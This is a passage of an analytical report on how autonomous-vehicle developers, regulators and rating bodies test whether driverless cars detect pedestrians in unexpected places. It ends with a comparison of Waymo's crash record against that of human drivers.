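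A developer could measure the gap directly by finding real midblock crossings in its recordings, rebuilding them in the simulator, and comparing when the software first detects the person. If the software detects the person at 85 metres in the recording but 95 metres in the simulation, the simulator overstates the detection distance by 10 metres. At 40 miles per hour, that adds more than half a second to the time available for braking. The check should cover crosswalks too, because a simulator could be accurate there but wrong midblock.

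### Dummies, volunteers and virtual pedestrians

Developers can stage rare hazards on closed courses, where the light, brakes and sensor noise are real. According to an older account in Communications of the ACM, Waymo has used one to stage surprises such as people jumping out of canvas bags and portable toilets, and had built more than 20,000 simulation scenarios there. Such surprises test more than a dummy crossing at the usual place does, but developers still have to guess what might happen.

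Aurora uses test tracks to record people in positions that its lorries seldom encounter. Its safety report includes a chart that sorts pedestrians by posture (standing, crouching or lying) and by place (off the road, near a vehicle on the shoulder, or in a lane). Aurora had never observed some of the rarest combinations on public roads, so it records people lying on a track parallel, perpendicular and diagonal to the lane, and uses the data to train and test its software. This is a good way to choose track tests, because the gaps in the chart show which recordings are missing. The chart would be more useful if it also gave the share of people the software missed in each position.

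Physical tests are slow, and developers can't safely send a real child running in front of a lorry. Waabi, a Canadian developer of driverless lorries, combines track tests with simulation. *The ultimate driving test for AI*, by its chief executive (Urtasun, 2025), describes how a real lorry drives on an empty track while an onboard computer inserts virtual road users into its live camera and lidar data within milliseconds. The lorry then physically brakes or steers to avoid them.

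Testing a real car against a simulated pedestrian includes the real brakes, tyres and computer delays, which an ordinary simulator can only approximate. But because the pedestrian is simulated, the test leaves doubts about whether the car would detect a real one. Urtasun calls dummies "fundamentally unrealistic", and she is right that there are few kinds and that they move stiffly. Still, a dummy reflects real light and laser pulses, so developers have good reason to use both dummies and simulated pedestrians.

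A public demonstration is much weaker evidence than a test programme. Aurora's *Prioritizing Safety* presents a lorry responding to a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstruction. This shows that the software can handle such a case, but not how often it does.

### What the scenario lists leave out

Before the San Francisco and Phoenix launch, Waymo checked its scenario list against what happened when the software drove on public roads with test drivers. It used 419 events in which another road user had caused the conflict and a simulation predicted a collision if the test driver had not intervened. The list did not cover 106 of them, or 25 per cent. In 46 of those, a vehicle left a parking space or driveway in a way the engineers had not included.

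Waymo added scenarios for the missing events, and Kusano and colleagues take the result as evidence that the list already covered most of what happens on the road. That is fair, but a quarter is a large share to have missed for a company that had been testing on roads for more than ten years. Cars leaving driveways are common, and if engineers who had thought about the problem for years missed many of the ways this can happen, their lists probably leave out far more of the rare hazards.

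Tests can miss hazards because the people who write them tend to share the designers' expectations. A team that assumes nobody walks on a freeway may leave pedestrians out of both the software and the freeway tests, and the software will then pass. Automatic search doesn't solve this by itself. It can try thousands of walking speeds for a simulated pedestrian, but it won't have the pedestrian push a bicycle unless somebody has included bicycles among the options.

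Developers can base tests on outside crash data. Aurora builds tests from NHTSA's classification of crash types, and it recreated fatal crashes that involved human-driven lorries on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. It reports that its software would have prevented all 29 of the crashes started by a vehicle the software could have been driving. But crash records don't include the camera and lidar data the lorry would have collected, so this is stronger evidence about driving decisions than about perception. Human crashes also reflect human weaknesses, so they may leave out scenes that confuse only software, such as a pickup being towed facing backwards.

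The University of Warwick's *Test Scenario* describes Safety Pool, a database the university manages through which organisations share test scenarios. A developer can use it to find scenarios that others have imagined as well as ones they have recorded. The developer could also pay outsiders to write tests without telling them how the software works. Tow-truck drivers and road workers would probably think of cases that software engineers wouldn't.

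### Releasing the software a little at a time

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a new version is ready. They include the collision-avoidance tests, predicted collision rates, compliance with traffic rules and interactions with pedestrians and cyclists. Another covers situations that could cause severe injuries, including how quickly Waymo is still discovering new ones. A company safety board makes the final decision. No single criterion automatically blocks a release, although individual events have blocked or restricted deployments.

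The board also decides how to release the software. It can exclude conditions such as dense fog, introduce the new version to the fleet gradually, limit the total miles the fleet may drive, and divide those miles among cities according to how well the company understands each one. During the first weeks, the company monitors the cars more closely to check whether they perform as expected from the tests.

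A staged release limits how many people a fault can harm, but it is a poor way to find rare faults. Suppose a new version mishandles a scene that occurs once in a million miles. If the company drives 100,000 miles before extending the release to the whole fleet, it has only about a 10 per cent chance of encountering that scene. Developers therefore have to find such faults in earlier tests, and a first stage without problems is only weak evidence that the new version has no rare faults.

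The method should work much better for common hazards, which makes Waymo's repeated entries into closed freeway lanes harder to excuse. A company that restarts gradually can still restart too soon if its tests don't reproduce the closures its cars will encounter.

### The numbers developers do not publish

None of these developers' documents gives how often the software misses or misjudges people in each setting, the figure that would best address the concern about unusual places. Kusano and colleagues report that Waymo's software passed in every group, but not its score in each group or how many scenarios were midblock. Favarò and colleagues deliberately leave out numerical targets, arguing that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. Aurora reports which pedestrians it has encountered, and Waabi reports how it tests, but neither gives miss rates.

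Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about publishing test results, but none that justify withholding every result. A miss can mean one bad video frame or a person the car never noticed, so two companies' rates may not be comparable. A company that tests on harder scenes will also look worse than one that tests on easy ones, and publishing the exact tests would let competitors train for them. These are reasons to publish definitions along with the results and to keep some tests secret.

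The paired test of the man on the crosswalk would be a good place to start. A developer could publish how often its software detected the same simulated people too late on crosswalks, midblock and on freeway shoulders, with the number of runs for each, without revealing how the software works. If the simulator makes people too easy to detect by the same amount in every setting, the rates would be too low, but the differences between settings would still be informative.

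## What do regulators and rating bodies require?

Regulators could make developers produce the figures they don't publish, but none of the regimes below explicitly requires them to report how often a car fails to detect people in each kind of place. The regimes mainly use fixed tests and audits. In a fixed test, the car has to stop for a dummy that moves at a set speed on a track. In an audit, officials or experts they appoint check the developer's safety case and how the company manages safety. Ratings mostly use fixed tests, while the newest rules for automated driving rely more on audits.

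### A pedestrian on the motorway

The clearest requirement for a hazard where none is expected is in the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023). It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself along a motorway at up to 130 km/h (81 mph) and a driver takes over on request. The system may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. Even so, it must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in front of the car, under these conditions:

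- Nothing hides the pedestrian.
- The pedestrian crosses at no more than 5 km/h.
- The car is travelling at no more than 60 km/h (37 mph).
- The expected point of impact is within 0.2 metres of the car's centre line.

The regulation is in force, but the United States and China do not apply it. Its drafters allowed for the possibility that pedestrians would be present even where they are banned. A developer working with a freeway operational design domain (ODD) could easily make the mistake of assuming they would not be.

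However, the figures cover only a narrow range of speeds. The original regulation limited the system to 60 km/h. The later version allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h it requires only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision" with a crossing pedestrian and sets no figure.

The requirement is stricter for a person standing still. The car must stop short of a stationary vehicle, a stationary person or a blocked lane at every speed the system operates at. A system that ignored stationary vehicles at high speed, as Ford's cruise control does, would fail. Someone walking may enter the lane too late for the car to stop, which is a physical reason to treat her differently. At 130 km/h, a car braking at 6 m/s² needs 109 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately. But a pedestrian crossing three lanes in plain view for the last 200 metres of the car's approach is as avoidable as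 one standing still, and the regulation sets no figure for that case.

### What the European Union tests

In the European Union, an authority must approve each type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the rules for automated driving systems (ADS) in three uses: driverless vehicles in a predefined area, driverless vehicles on a fixed route, and automated valet parking. The regulation is in force, but the wider approval scheme allows only 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission began to lift that cap in March 2026, starting with valet parking.

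The regulation includes a table of ordinary events to help manufacturers choose scenarios. The table gives the same response, "Yield, decelerate, stop", for pedestrians crossing inside and outside a crosswalk. Uber's software assigned a goal only to pedestrians in a crosswalk. A manufacturer that used this table could hardly claim that midblock crossings were unforeseeable.

On urban and rural roads, a car travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who is crossing at up to 5 km/h. Both speeds were higher in the Tempe crash, where Elaine Herzberg was walking at roughly 1.7 m/s (6 km/h) and the car was travelling at about 71 km/h. A car could therefore meet this requirement and still hit someone in her position.

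The manufacturer must still consider such a case, because the ADS also has to handle "all reasonably foreseeable critical traffic scenarios" in its ODD. The manufacturer must generate scenarios beyond the listed ones and give evidence for its assumptions. Under the regulation, the values it uses shouldn't be limited to those already found in databases. This is good advice for rare hazards, since a database will seldom contain the fastest pedestrian or the strangest place to cross. But while the 5 km/h test gives the authority a figure, here the authority depends on the manufacturer's judgement of what is foreseeable.

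If something hides the pedestrian at first, the car must slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. In Santa Monica, where the robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), that would mean hitting the child at no more than about 7 km/h. The requirement doesn't specify how long the pedestrian is visible. With the braking figures the regulation uses elsewhere (deceleration of 6 m/s², a 0.1-second delay, and 0.3 seconds to reach full braking), slowing by 20 km/h takes about 1.2 seconds. The test is therefore much easier if the dummy appears two seconds before impact than if it appears less than one second before.

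The minimum track tests are broader than a single crossing dummy. They include:

- a pedestrian standing in the lane, walking along it or swerving within it
- a pedestrian crossing near other objects, such as a ball or a shopping bag
- a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or a fallen traffic sign in the lane
- several obstacles in a row
- an obstacle on a bend.

In another test, for false alarms, the car must not brake harder than 5 m/s² for something it can safely drive over, such as a manhole lid or a small branch. On public roads, the authority also checks how the car responds to roadworks marked with signs and cones. Waymo's freeway incidents involved hazards of this kind, though one successful pass through a work zone would be weak evidence of how often a fleet enters closed lanes.

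The authority chooses the combinations of speed, target type, target position and road curvature, and it can request extra scenarios, so a manufacturer can't be sure of passing by preparing for one exact scene. The authority cannot base approval on simulation alone. It could repeat a test with the same pedestrian on a crosswalk and away from one, but nothing explicitly requires it to.

### What the European Union audits

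Besides the tests, approval requires the authority to assess the manufacturer's safety concept, which explains how the vehicle stays safe in its ODD. The authority also audits the company's safety management system, meaning its processes for finding and controlling risks. A certificate for the management system lasts up to three years, and the authority must withdraw it if the company does not immediately address major failings.

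The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle doesn't increase risk compared with manually driven vehicles, both overall and in each safety-relevant scenario. The scenario requirement is the closest any of these regimes comes to requiring separate evidence for separate settings. It could stop good results at crosswalks from hiding bad ones midblock, but only if the manufacturer treats the two settings as different scenarios.

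For the overall comparison, the regulation suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. A fleet of 4,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, would reach that limit with about 1.5 deaths a year. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate is below the limit, the fleet would have to drive about 30 million hours without a death, which would take about two years. No manufacturer could do that before approval, so the authority has to rely on other evidence.

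The rule on what to do after a crash is sensible, but it can miss an unusual case. The vehicle must aim to stop and then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a standstill in the safest possible place. Cruise's robotaxi was doing something similar when it pulled over with a woman underneath it. The vehicle may not resume normal operation until a check confirms that it is safe, but the ADS can do this check itself. In the Cruise crash, the software had misjudged where the woman was, so a self-check might have repeated the mistake.

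The European Commission's amendment for valet parking, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), includes tests of how a hazard's location affects the vehicle's response. It limits vehicles to 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with road users and obstacles in their path. Testers place the "smallest relevant object" at eight positions, including behind a curve, at the top and bottom of ramps and in the middle of a parking space. Before the vehicle sets off, they also place the object around it. This would have been a useful test for the Zoox vehicles that could lose track of a person beside them.

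Using the same object in every position makes the results easy to compare, but the choice of object is a weak point. The regulation defines it as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies what that is. A system that often missed a crawling toddler could, in principle, be tested with a larger object. An authority should therefore ask why the manufacturer chose that size, and use its power to add tests.

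### The new global rules

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The forum adopted two texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 is for countries whose authorities recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

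Neither Regulation 185 nor the global technical regulation had automatically become binding by December 2026. A United Nations treaty notice (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) had reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley.

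Under the new rules, a manufacturer has to:

- run an audited safety management system for the whole life of the ADS
- present a safety case showing that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk
- show that its simulations and other tests are credible
- record safety-relevant data, monitor vehicles in service and report the results.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the texts rely more on these duties than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to session reports attached to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that catalogues vehicle rules. An annex lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals that manufacturers should consider. Delegates also discussed whether to count animals as road users, and some asked whether a car would then have to respond to insects.

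The ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. This standard is demanding for a towed pickup or a row of cones, which most people understand easily. It is much weaker for a dark, stationary car on an empty motorway, where even attentive people can react late because they don't expect it. A safety case that relied on the human comparison could therefore accept poor performance on hazards that both the software and human drivers are unprepared for.

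Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. In September 2026 Britain submitted a paper on inconsistencies in Regulation 185. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, some requirements have no provision for assessing them, and some assessments have no matching requirement. This matters for hazards in unusual places because an auditor with no instructions for checking a broad duty may check very little. A guidance document that went to the forum in November is meant to make authorities' practice more consistent.

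Britain has also raised the question of what an ADS should do when expected remote support doesn't arrive. The school-bus incident in Austin suggests the further question of what an ADS should do when the support is wrong.

Japan warned in October that when a single network does the whole driving task, it can be hard to see how it reaches decisions or to find the cause of a crash. According to a later Japanese summary on GlobalAutoRegs, governments and companies broadly agreed that Regulation 185 can apply to such networks without treating them as a special case. This avoids favouring one design over another, but auditors will find it harder to question assumptions that nobody wrote down.

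### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but the government planned to implement it fully only in the second half of 2027. The Act requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use when they authorise vehicles and check them in service. Ministers must write the principles with the aim of making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and making roads safer overall.

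The Act doesn't contain a pedestrian test, so how much it helps in unusual places will depend on how specific the principles are. A principle that applied separately to different road users and settings would be much stronger than one that applied only to average performance across all driving. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information, and provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them without assigning blame. Both measures would help because only the developer holds the logs.

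China has chosen mandatory national standards. GlobalAutoRegs lists one, GB 44721:2026, which covers ADS in cars, buses and lorries. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), China's representative said in January 2026 that the national rule builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions. The rule presumably combines a safety case with more specific tests, which could give auditors more to assess.

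In September 2025, China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard for driver assistance, planned to take effect in 2027. It combines track and road tests with requirements for monitoring the driver. Making standards mandatory for both driver assistance and ADSs is sensible, because a driver-assistance system that misses a stopped lorry can kill people as easily as an ADS that does.

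### The United States after Tempe

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and no federal standard tests whether an ADS drives safely. The NTSB found after the Tempe crash that federal guidance provided no means of evaluating one. It made six recommendations:

- NHTSA should require companies that test an ADS on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment.
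- NHTSA should evaluate these assessments and decide whether the safeguards are adequate.
- Arizona should require an application explaining how a company will manage the risk of crashes and inattentive operators.
- Arizona should have experts review the applications.
- The association of state motor vehicle administrators should encourage other states to do the same.
- Uber should finish setting up its safety management system.

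NHTSA has not made the self-assessments mandatory. In July 2026 it asked for comments on new guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, work zones and remote assistance, but GlobalAutoRegs describes the guidance as voluntary. The comment period runs until July 2027, more than nine years after Herzberg's death. A 2021 Arizona law on driverless vehicles requires companies to provide a plan for dealing with the police and a signed statement about the vehicle's abilities, which is much less than the expert review the NTSB wanted.

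NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes under its Standing General Order, which it issued in 2021 and amended in 2025. The order covers both automated driving systems and the more capable driver-assistance systems. It has revealed crashes that the public might never have heard of, but it doesn't require companies to prove beforehand that their systems are safe. It also doesn't require them to report drives without a crash, such as when a car gets through a work zone without hitting anything.

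Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, which NHTSA issued in 2024, requires automatic emergency braking in nearly all new cars and light trucks. As issued, it gives most manufacturers until September 2029 to comply. In the track tests, the car must stop without touching a pedestrian dummy that crosses its path, stands in the lane or walks along it. Some tests take place in darkness, and in one a child dummy runs out from behind parked cars. The standard also tests for needless braking, for instance at a steel plate in the road.

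The night tests address one of the main weaknesses in Tempe. The dummy also crosses without a crosswalk, so in a narrow sense every crossing test is midblock. But a bare test track lacks the parked cars, posts and shop signs of a dark city road. A detector could do well there because the dummy is the only upright object in view.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in Congress, would require ADS developers to have a safety case. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its current term ends in January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it. A federal requirement would close the largest gap in American regulation, but it would add little to the present self-assessments if NHTSA lacked the staff or power to challenge the safety cases.

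California has gone further than the federal government. A company needs separate permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a driver, test without one and offer a service to the public. The company must also define its ODD and certify that its vehicles are safe to operate there. In 2025 the department proposed requiring a safety case with each application. Since July 2026, police have been able to issue a company a notice when one of its driverless cars breaks a traffic law.

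The state's strongest power is its ability to restrict permits, which it used against Waymo's freeway driving in November. This protects people only after a pattern of failures has appeared, and it would be better to find the pattern earlier. The federal government has no comparable permit system.

### How a car can learn the standard dummy

Euro NCAP rates new cars in Europe, and the IIHS is its American counterpart. Neither can ban a car, but manufacturers advertise good ratings, so the tests strongly influence design. The European Commission's 2022 regulation also suggests Euro NCAP's scenarios as guidance for testing whether an ADS avoids pedestrians and cyclists.

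A rating has to be fair to every manufacturer, so testers control the scene tightly enough that any difference in performance probably comes from the cars. An older version of Euro NCAP's *AEB LSS VRU Test Protocol* gives separate procedures, with tolerances, for measuring the background light, the light along the car's path and the light along the dummy's path. The standard adult dummy wears a black top and blue trousers, and its size, leg movement and radar reflection are also standardised.

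Precise tests also give manufacturers a target to tune for, as the IIHS found with crash protection in 2016. It took seven small SUVs with its top rating in a test where the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and ran the same test on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned the top rating there, because manufacturers had strengthened the side that the IIHS tested.

Emergency braking can have a similar weakness. In January 2025 the IIHS published an experiment with three 2023 models, a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each drove at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark, and the researchers varied the dummy's clothes. The Honda and the Mazda each hit the dummy in more than 80% of their runs, and the Subaru hit it only once. The Honda's and Mazda's systems failed when the dummy wore reflective strips placed like those on a road worker's clothing,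 even though such strips make a person easier for a human driver to see.

The IIHS result resembles SMIRK's trouble with the construction worker, but it is more worrying in one respect because people could buy these cars. It doesn't prove that the manufacturers tuned their systems to the standard dummy, since reflected headlight glare may have hidden the person's outline from the camera. A system could have that weakness even if its developer had never heard of the rating. Whatever the cause, a test with only dark clothing would not have revealed the problem. The Subaru's result shows that it was solvable with equipment already on sale.

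In 2026, Euro NCAP made its tests harder to tune a car to. The tests still cover adults and children who cross, step out from behind parked cars or walk along the road, by day and at night. The new protocols add variations on these scenes to check whether performance is robust. Manufacturers also submit predicted results for many combinations of speed and position, and testers check a sample. A system therefore has to handle many more cases, but most are close variations on the same few scenes, and none involves a person sitting on a motorway or lying under a car.

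### Fixed tests or audits?

A large advantage of fixed tests is that anyone with a track and the right dummy can repeat them. A company can't dispute a collision in the test, and a regulator can compare this year's software with last year's. Fixed tests also enforce a minimum standard well. Before regulators and rating bodies tested in the dark, a manufacturer could sell a pedestrian-braking system that barely worked at night and still receive a good score.

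The weakness of fixed tests is that the developer knows the scenarios in advance. Suppose a car fails in 5 per cent of the 1,920 versions of the crossing described in the previous section. If the regulator always uses the same ten versions, the developer can fix those ten and pass. If the regulator draws ten at random after the software is final, it has a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one failure (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 59 draws, the chance is 95 per cent. The regulator can still repeat a random test afterwards if it records every setting it used.

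Random draws still can't include anything missing from the list of options, and they are inefficient for finding rare faults. A tester would need about 3,000 draws, far too many for a test track, to be equally confident of finding a failure that occurs in 1 version in 1,000.

An audit can address the missing options. A good auditor who reads the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crossings would ask what happens when they cross elsewhere, without needing to run a test. The auditor can also examine the training data, how the company handles near misses, and whether it has listed its assumptions.

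The quality of an audit depends on the auditor, who usually has less time and knowledge of the system than the people who wrote the safety case. The EU regulation requires auditors to be competent in the main standards for vehicle faults, system limitations and cybersecurity, but it doesn't specifically require expertise in machine learning. It describes the assessment as spot checks. The most detailed hazard analysis stays with the manufacturer, and the authority can inspect it but the public can't. Two competent auditors could reach opposite conclusions from the same documents, and outsiders would struggle to tell which was right.

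Much of the disagreement will be about what "reasonably foreseeable" means. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), a presentation by the engineering association on a standard for assumptions about foreseeable behavior, asks whether a driver should expect a pedestrian on the sidewalk to jump into the road without warning. Always expecting this would be impractical, but a company could use the same phrase to exclude midblock crossings on a road where they happen every day. An auditor should therefore ask for counts of what happens on the road rather than accept an engineer's sense of what is normal.

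Monitoring after approval can correct some of an auditor's mistakes, if it doesn't depend on the system under review. At the October UN session, the European Commission presented research on indicators such as the distance to the vehicle ahead and the time left before a collision. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the researchers tested them on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American driving study. Distance separated crashes from normal driving fairly well, with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But these indicators would miss anyone the car hadn't detected, unless someone reprocessed the recordings.

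On balance, regulators need the audit to decide what to test and the tests to check the audit's conclusions. The EU regulation comes closest to this combination. Its main shortcoming is that it lets the authority vary the test location but doesn't require it. Requiring tests of the same dummy at a crosswalk, midblock and on a motorway shoulder, in clothes the manufacturer doesn't know in advance, would add a few days of track testing. These tests would not cover every strange hazard, but they would check an assumption that most of these regimes leave to the developer.

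### The regimes compared

| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Test or proof | Covers a hazard where none is expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, automated lane keeping | In force where countries apply it | Fixed limits, tests and an audit | Yes: pedestrians on motorways, but with a firm figure only up to 60 km/h if they are crossing |
| UN Regulation 185, ADS | Adopted in June; objection period runs to late January 2027 | Safety case, audit and monitoring | Through a broad duty; depends on the auditor |
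| UN Global Technical Regulation 26, ADS | Adopted in June; needs national rulemaking | Safety case, safety management system and monitoring | Through a broad duty |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426, ADS | In force; numbers capped for most uses | Track and road tests, safety concept and audit | Yes: lists crossings outside crosswalks and objects in the lane |
| EU amendment 2026/481, valet parking | In force | Same object in eight positions, and other tests | Yes, but the manufacturer specifies the object |
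| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law; full operation planned for late 2027 | Authorisation under safety principles | Depends on the principles |
| China, GB 44721:2026, ADS | Issued as a mandatory standard | Builds on the UN draft, with more detail | Probably, through a similar broad duty |
| China, driver assistance | Draft of 2025; planned start in 2027 | Track tests, road tests and driver monitoring | Depends on the scenes tested |
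| US Standard 127, emergency braking | Issued; compliance from September 2029 as issued | Fixed track tests by day and night | Partly: no crosswalk, but a simple scene |
| US Standing General Order | Issued in 2021, amended in 2025 | Crash reports | Only after a reportable crash |
| US SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 | Pending bill | Safety case | Would depend on the case and who reviews it |
| California permits | In force | Defined ODD and company certification | No specific test, but the state can restrict a permit |
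| Euro NCAP, 2026 protocols | Voluntary rating | Track tests with variations | Partly: varied crossings, few unusual places |
| IIHS pedestrian rating | Voluntary rating | Fixed track tests by day and night | Partly; its separate clothing experiment tested unusual appearance |

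## Does a good overall crash record settle the concern?

A company whose cars rarely injure anyone could reasonably question the need to publish how often they fail to detect people in each kind of place, and Waymo has the strongest case for doing so. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance. That record largely answers the concern for midblock pedestrians as a whole, but it is weak evidence about smaller groups, freeways and new software.

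### Seven pedestrian crashes instead of 93

Waymo publishes a running comparison of its crash record with that of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault. The totals in the first and last rows are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
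|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury, cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Injury, vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

Seven is a small count, so chance could have affected it. If the 93 is exact, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the pedestrian reduction runs from 84 to 97 per cent. Waymo's researchers found a reduction of 92 per cent in the latest peer-reviewed version, which covers 56.7 million miles. The reduction has therefore stayed about the same, while the mileage has since grown almost fivefold.

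The expected numbers are based on the number of police-reported passenger-vehicle crashes per mile people drove in the same counties, excluding freeways. The researchers raised the injury rate because, by a federal estimate, 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. They also gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, since crowded areas have more crashes per mile.

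Any of these steps could be somewhat wrong, but such errors are unlikely to account for such a large difference. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89 per cent lower. The researchers could not adjust for the time of day. Crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison makes Waymo look safer than it should if its cars drive less at those hours than other cars do, and less safe than it should if they drive more.

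An independent study also found a large reduction in crashes. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read companies' accounts of their crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. That is 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers, and the rate of injury crashes was 81 per cent lower. The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage, and other companies don't publish theirs.

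The two analyses differ most on Austin, where the IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers and Waymo reports 84 per cent fewer injury crashes, though the IIHS sample there was small. In San Francisco, the IIHS found 35 per cent fewer crashes and Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes. The two analyses count different kinds of crash, and the IIHS compared Waymo with drivers across the whole urban area without giving more weight to the busy streets where Waymo's cars mostly drive. The size of the reduction therefore depends heavily on the method.

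### What seven crashes can rule out

Waymo's summary does not separate midblock crashes from those at crosswalks, but even the worst case would be fairly reassuring. If a quarter of the 93 crashes expected of human drivers, about 23, were midblock, and all seven of Waymo's were too, its cars would still have had 70 per cent fewer midblock crashes than human drivers. Even 14 crashes, the top of the confidence interval, would be almost 40 per cent fewer. A quarter is probably a cautious guess, since about half the casualties in the English police data were crossing away from any pedestrian crossing.

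A system that often failed to notice midblock pedestrians is very unlikely to have injured so few people on city streets. But any group that accounts for fewer than seven of the 93 expected crashes (about 8 per cent) could be worse off with Waymo's cars than with human drivers without contradicting the totals. People lying in the road, road workers and people crossing unlit roads could each be such a group.

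### People also miss what they do not expect

Human drivers also expect different things in different places, so a robotaxi that sometimes misses people in unusual places may still be better than the driver it replaces. Psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a mock baggage search by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags with a target fell from 50 to 1 per cent.

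*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) found the same effect in driving. Licensed drivers watched dashcam clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard. They missed 18.2 per cent of hazards when half the clips contained one, and 39.7 per cent when only 4 per cent did. In another of the study's experiments, drivers missed 36.6 per cent of hazards when 10 per cent of clips contained one, and 57 per cent when 1 per cent did. The NTSB cited the 57 per cent figure after the Ford crashes. Warning drivers about the effect beforehand made no significant difference.

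False alarms fell too, from 8.6 to 1.4 per cent of the safe clips in the first experiment. The drivers wanted stronger evidence before reporting a hazard, but they were no worse at telling hazardous clips from safe ones. On a real road, fewer false alarms would not make up for more misses, because a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

People tend to miss things more often when they are rare, and this low prevalence effect applies even to very dangerous road hazards. In *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, Song and Wolfe (2024) looked at the quarter of hazards that other drivers had rated most dangerous. With feedback after each clip, drivers missed these hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare.

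Crash investigators say a driver "looked but failed to see" when, for example, the driver checks a junction and then pulls out in front of a motorcycle in plain view. Such errors are hard to prove because investigators often have to rely on the driver's memory. In *Safety in numbers*, Beanland, Lenné and Underwood asked people in a driving simulator to report every bus and motorcycle, to test whether rarity contributes to these errors. People were slower to detect whichever type of vehicle was rare.

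These percentages are not miss rates for real driving, and researchers dispute the cause of the effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most of the misses to lapses of attention, which software does not have. If people instead miss rare targets because they require stronger evidence before reporting one, software can share that weakness. A developer can correct it by lowering the software's threshold in every car at once, while nobody has found an equally simple correction for human drivers.

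### Would an attentive driver have hit the child harder?

The average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Streetsblog USA (2026) made this complaint in its headline on the IIHS study. Waymo therefore also uses a model of a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). The model estimates when such a driver would respond to a hazard and how the car would then slow.

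After the Santa Monica crash, Waymo (2026) said its car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 before hitting the girl, and that its model driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. An impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6, so the lower speed would be a substantial benefit.

The claim is plausible. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6 mph but only 1.3 metres to slow to 14 mph. At 17 mph, a car covers the extra 2.3 metres in 0.3 seconds. The model driver would therefore only have to brake 0.3 seconds later than Waymo's software to produce the difference.

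But Waymo places its model driver "in this same situation", which presumably includes the speed of 17 mph. The critics' objection is that a careful driver might have been going slower beside a queue of cars at a school. A rough calculation shows how much that could matter:

- Suppose Waymo's brakes took effect 0.3 seconds after the girl came into view. The car was then about 5.9 metres from her (7.6 m/s × 0.3 s + 3.6 m).
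- An attentive driver at the same distance, whose brakes took effect after 0.6 seconds, would have stopped in time from 13 mph.
- Waymo's own car would have stopped in time from about 16 mph.

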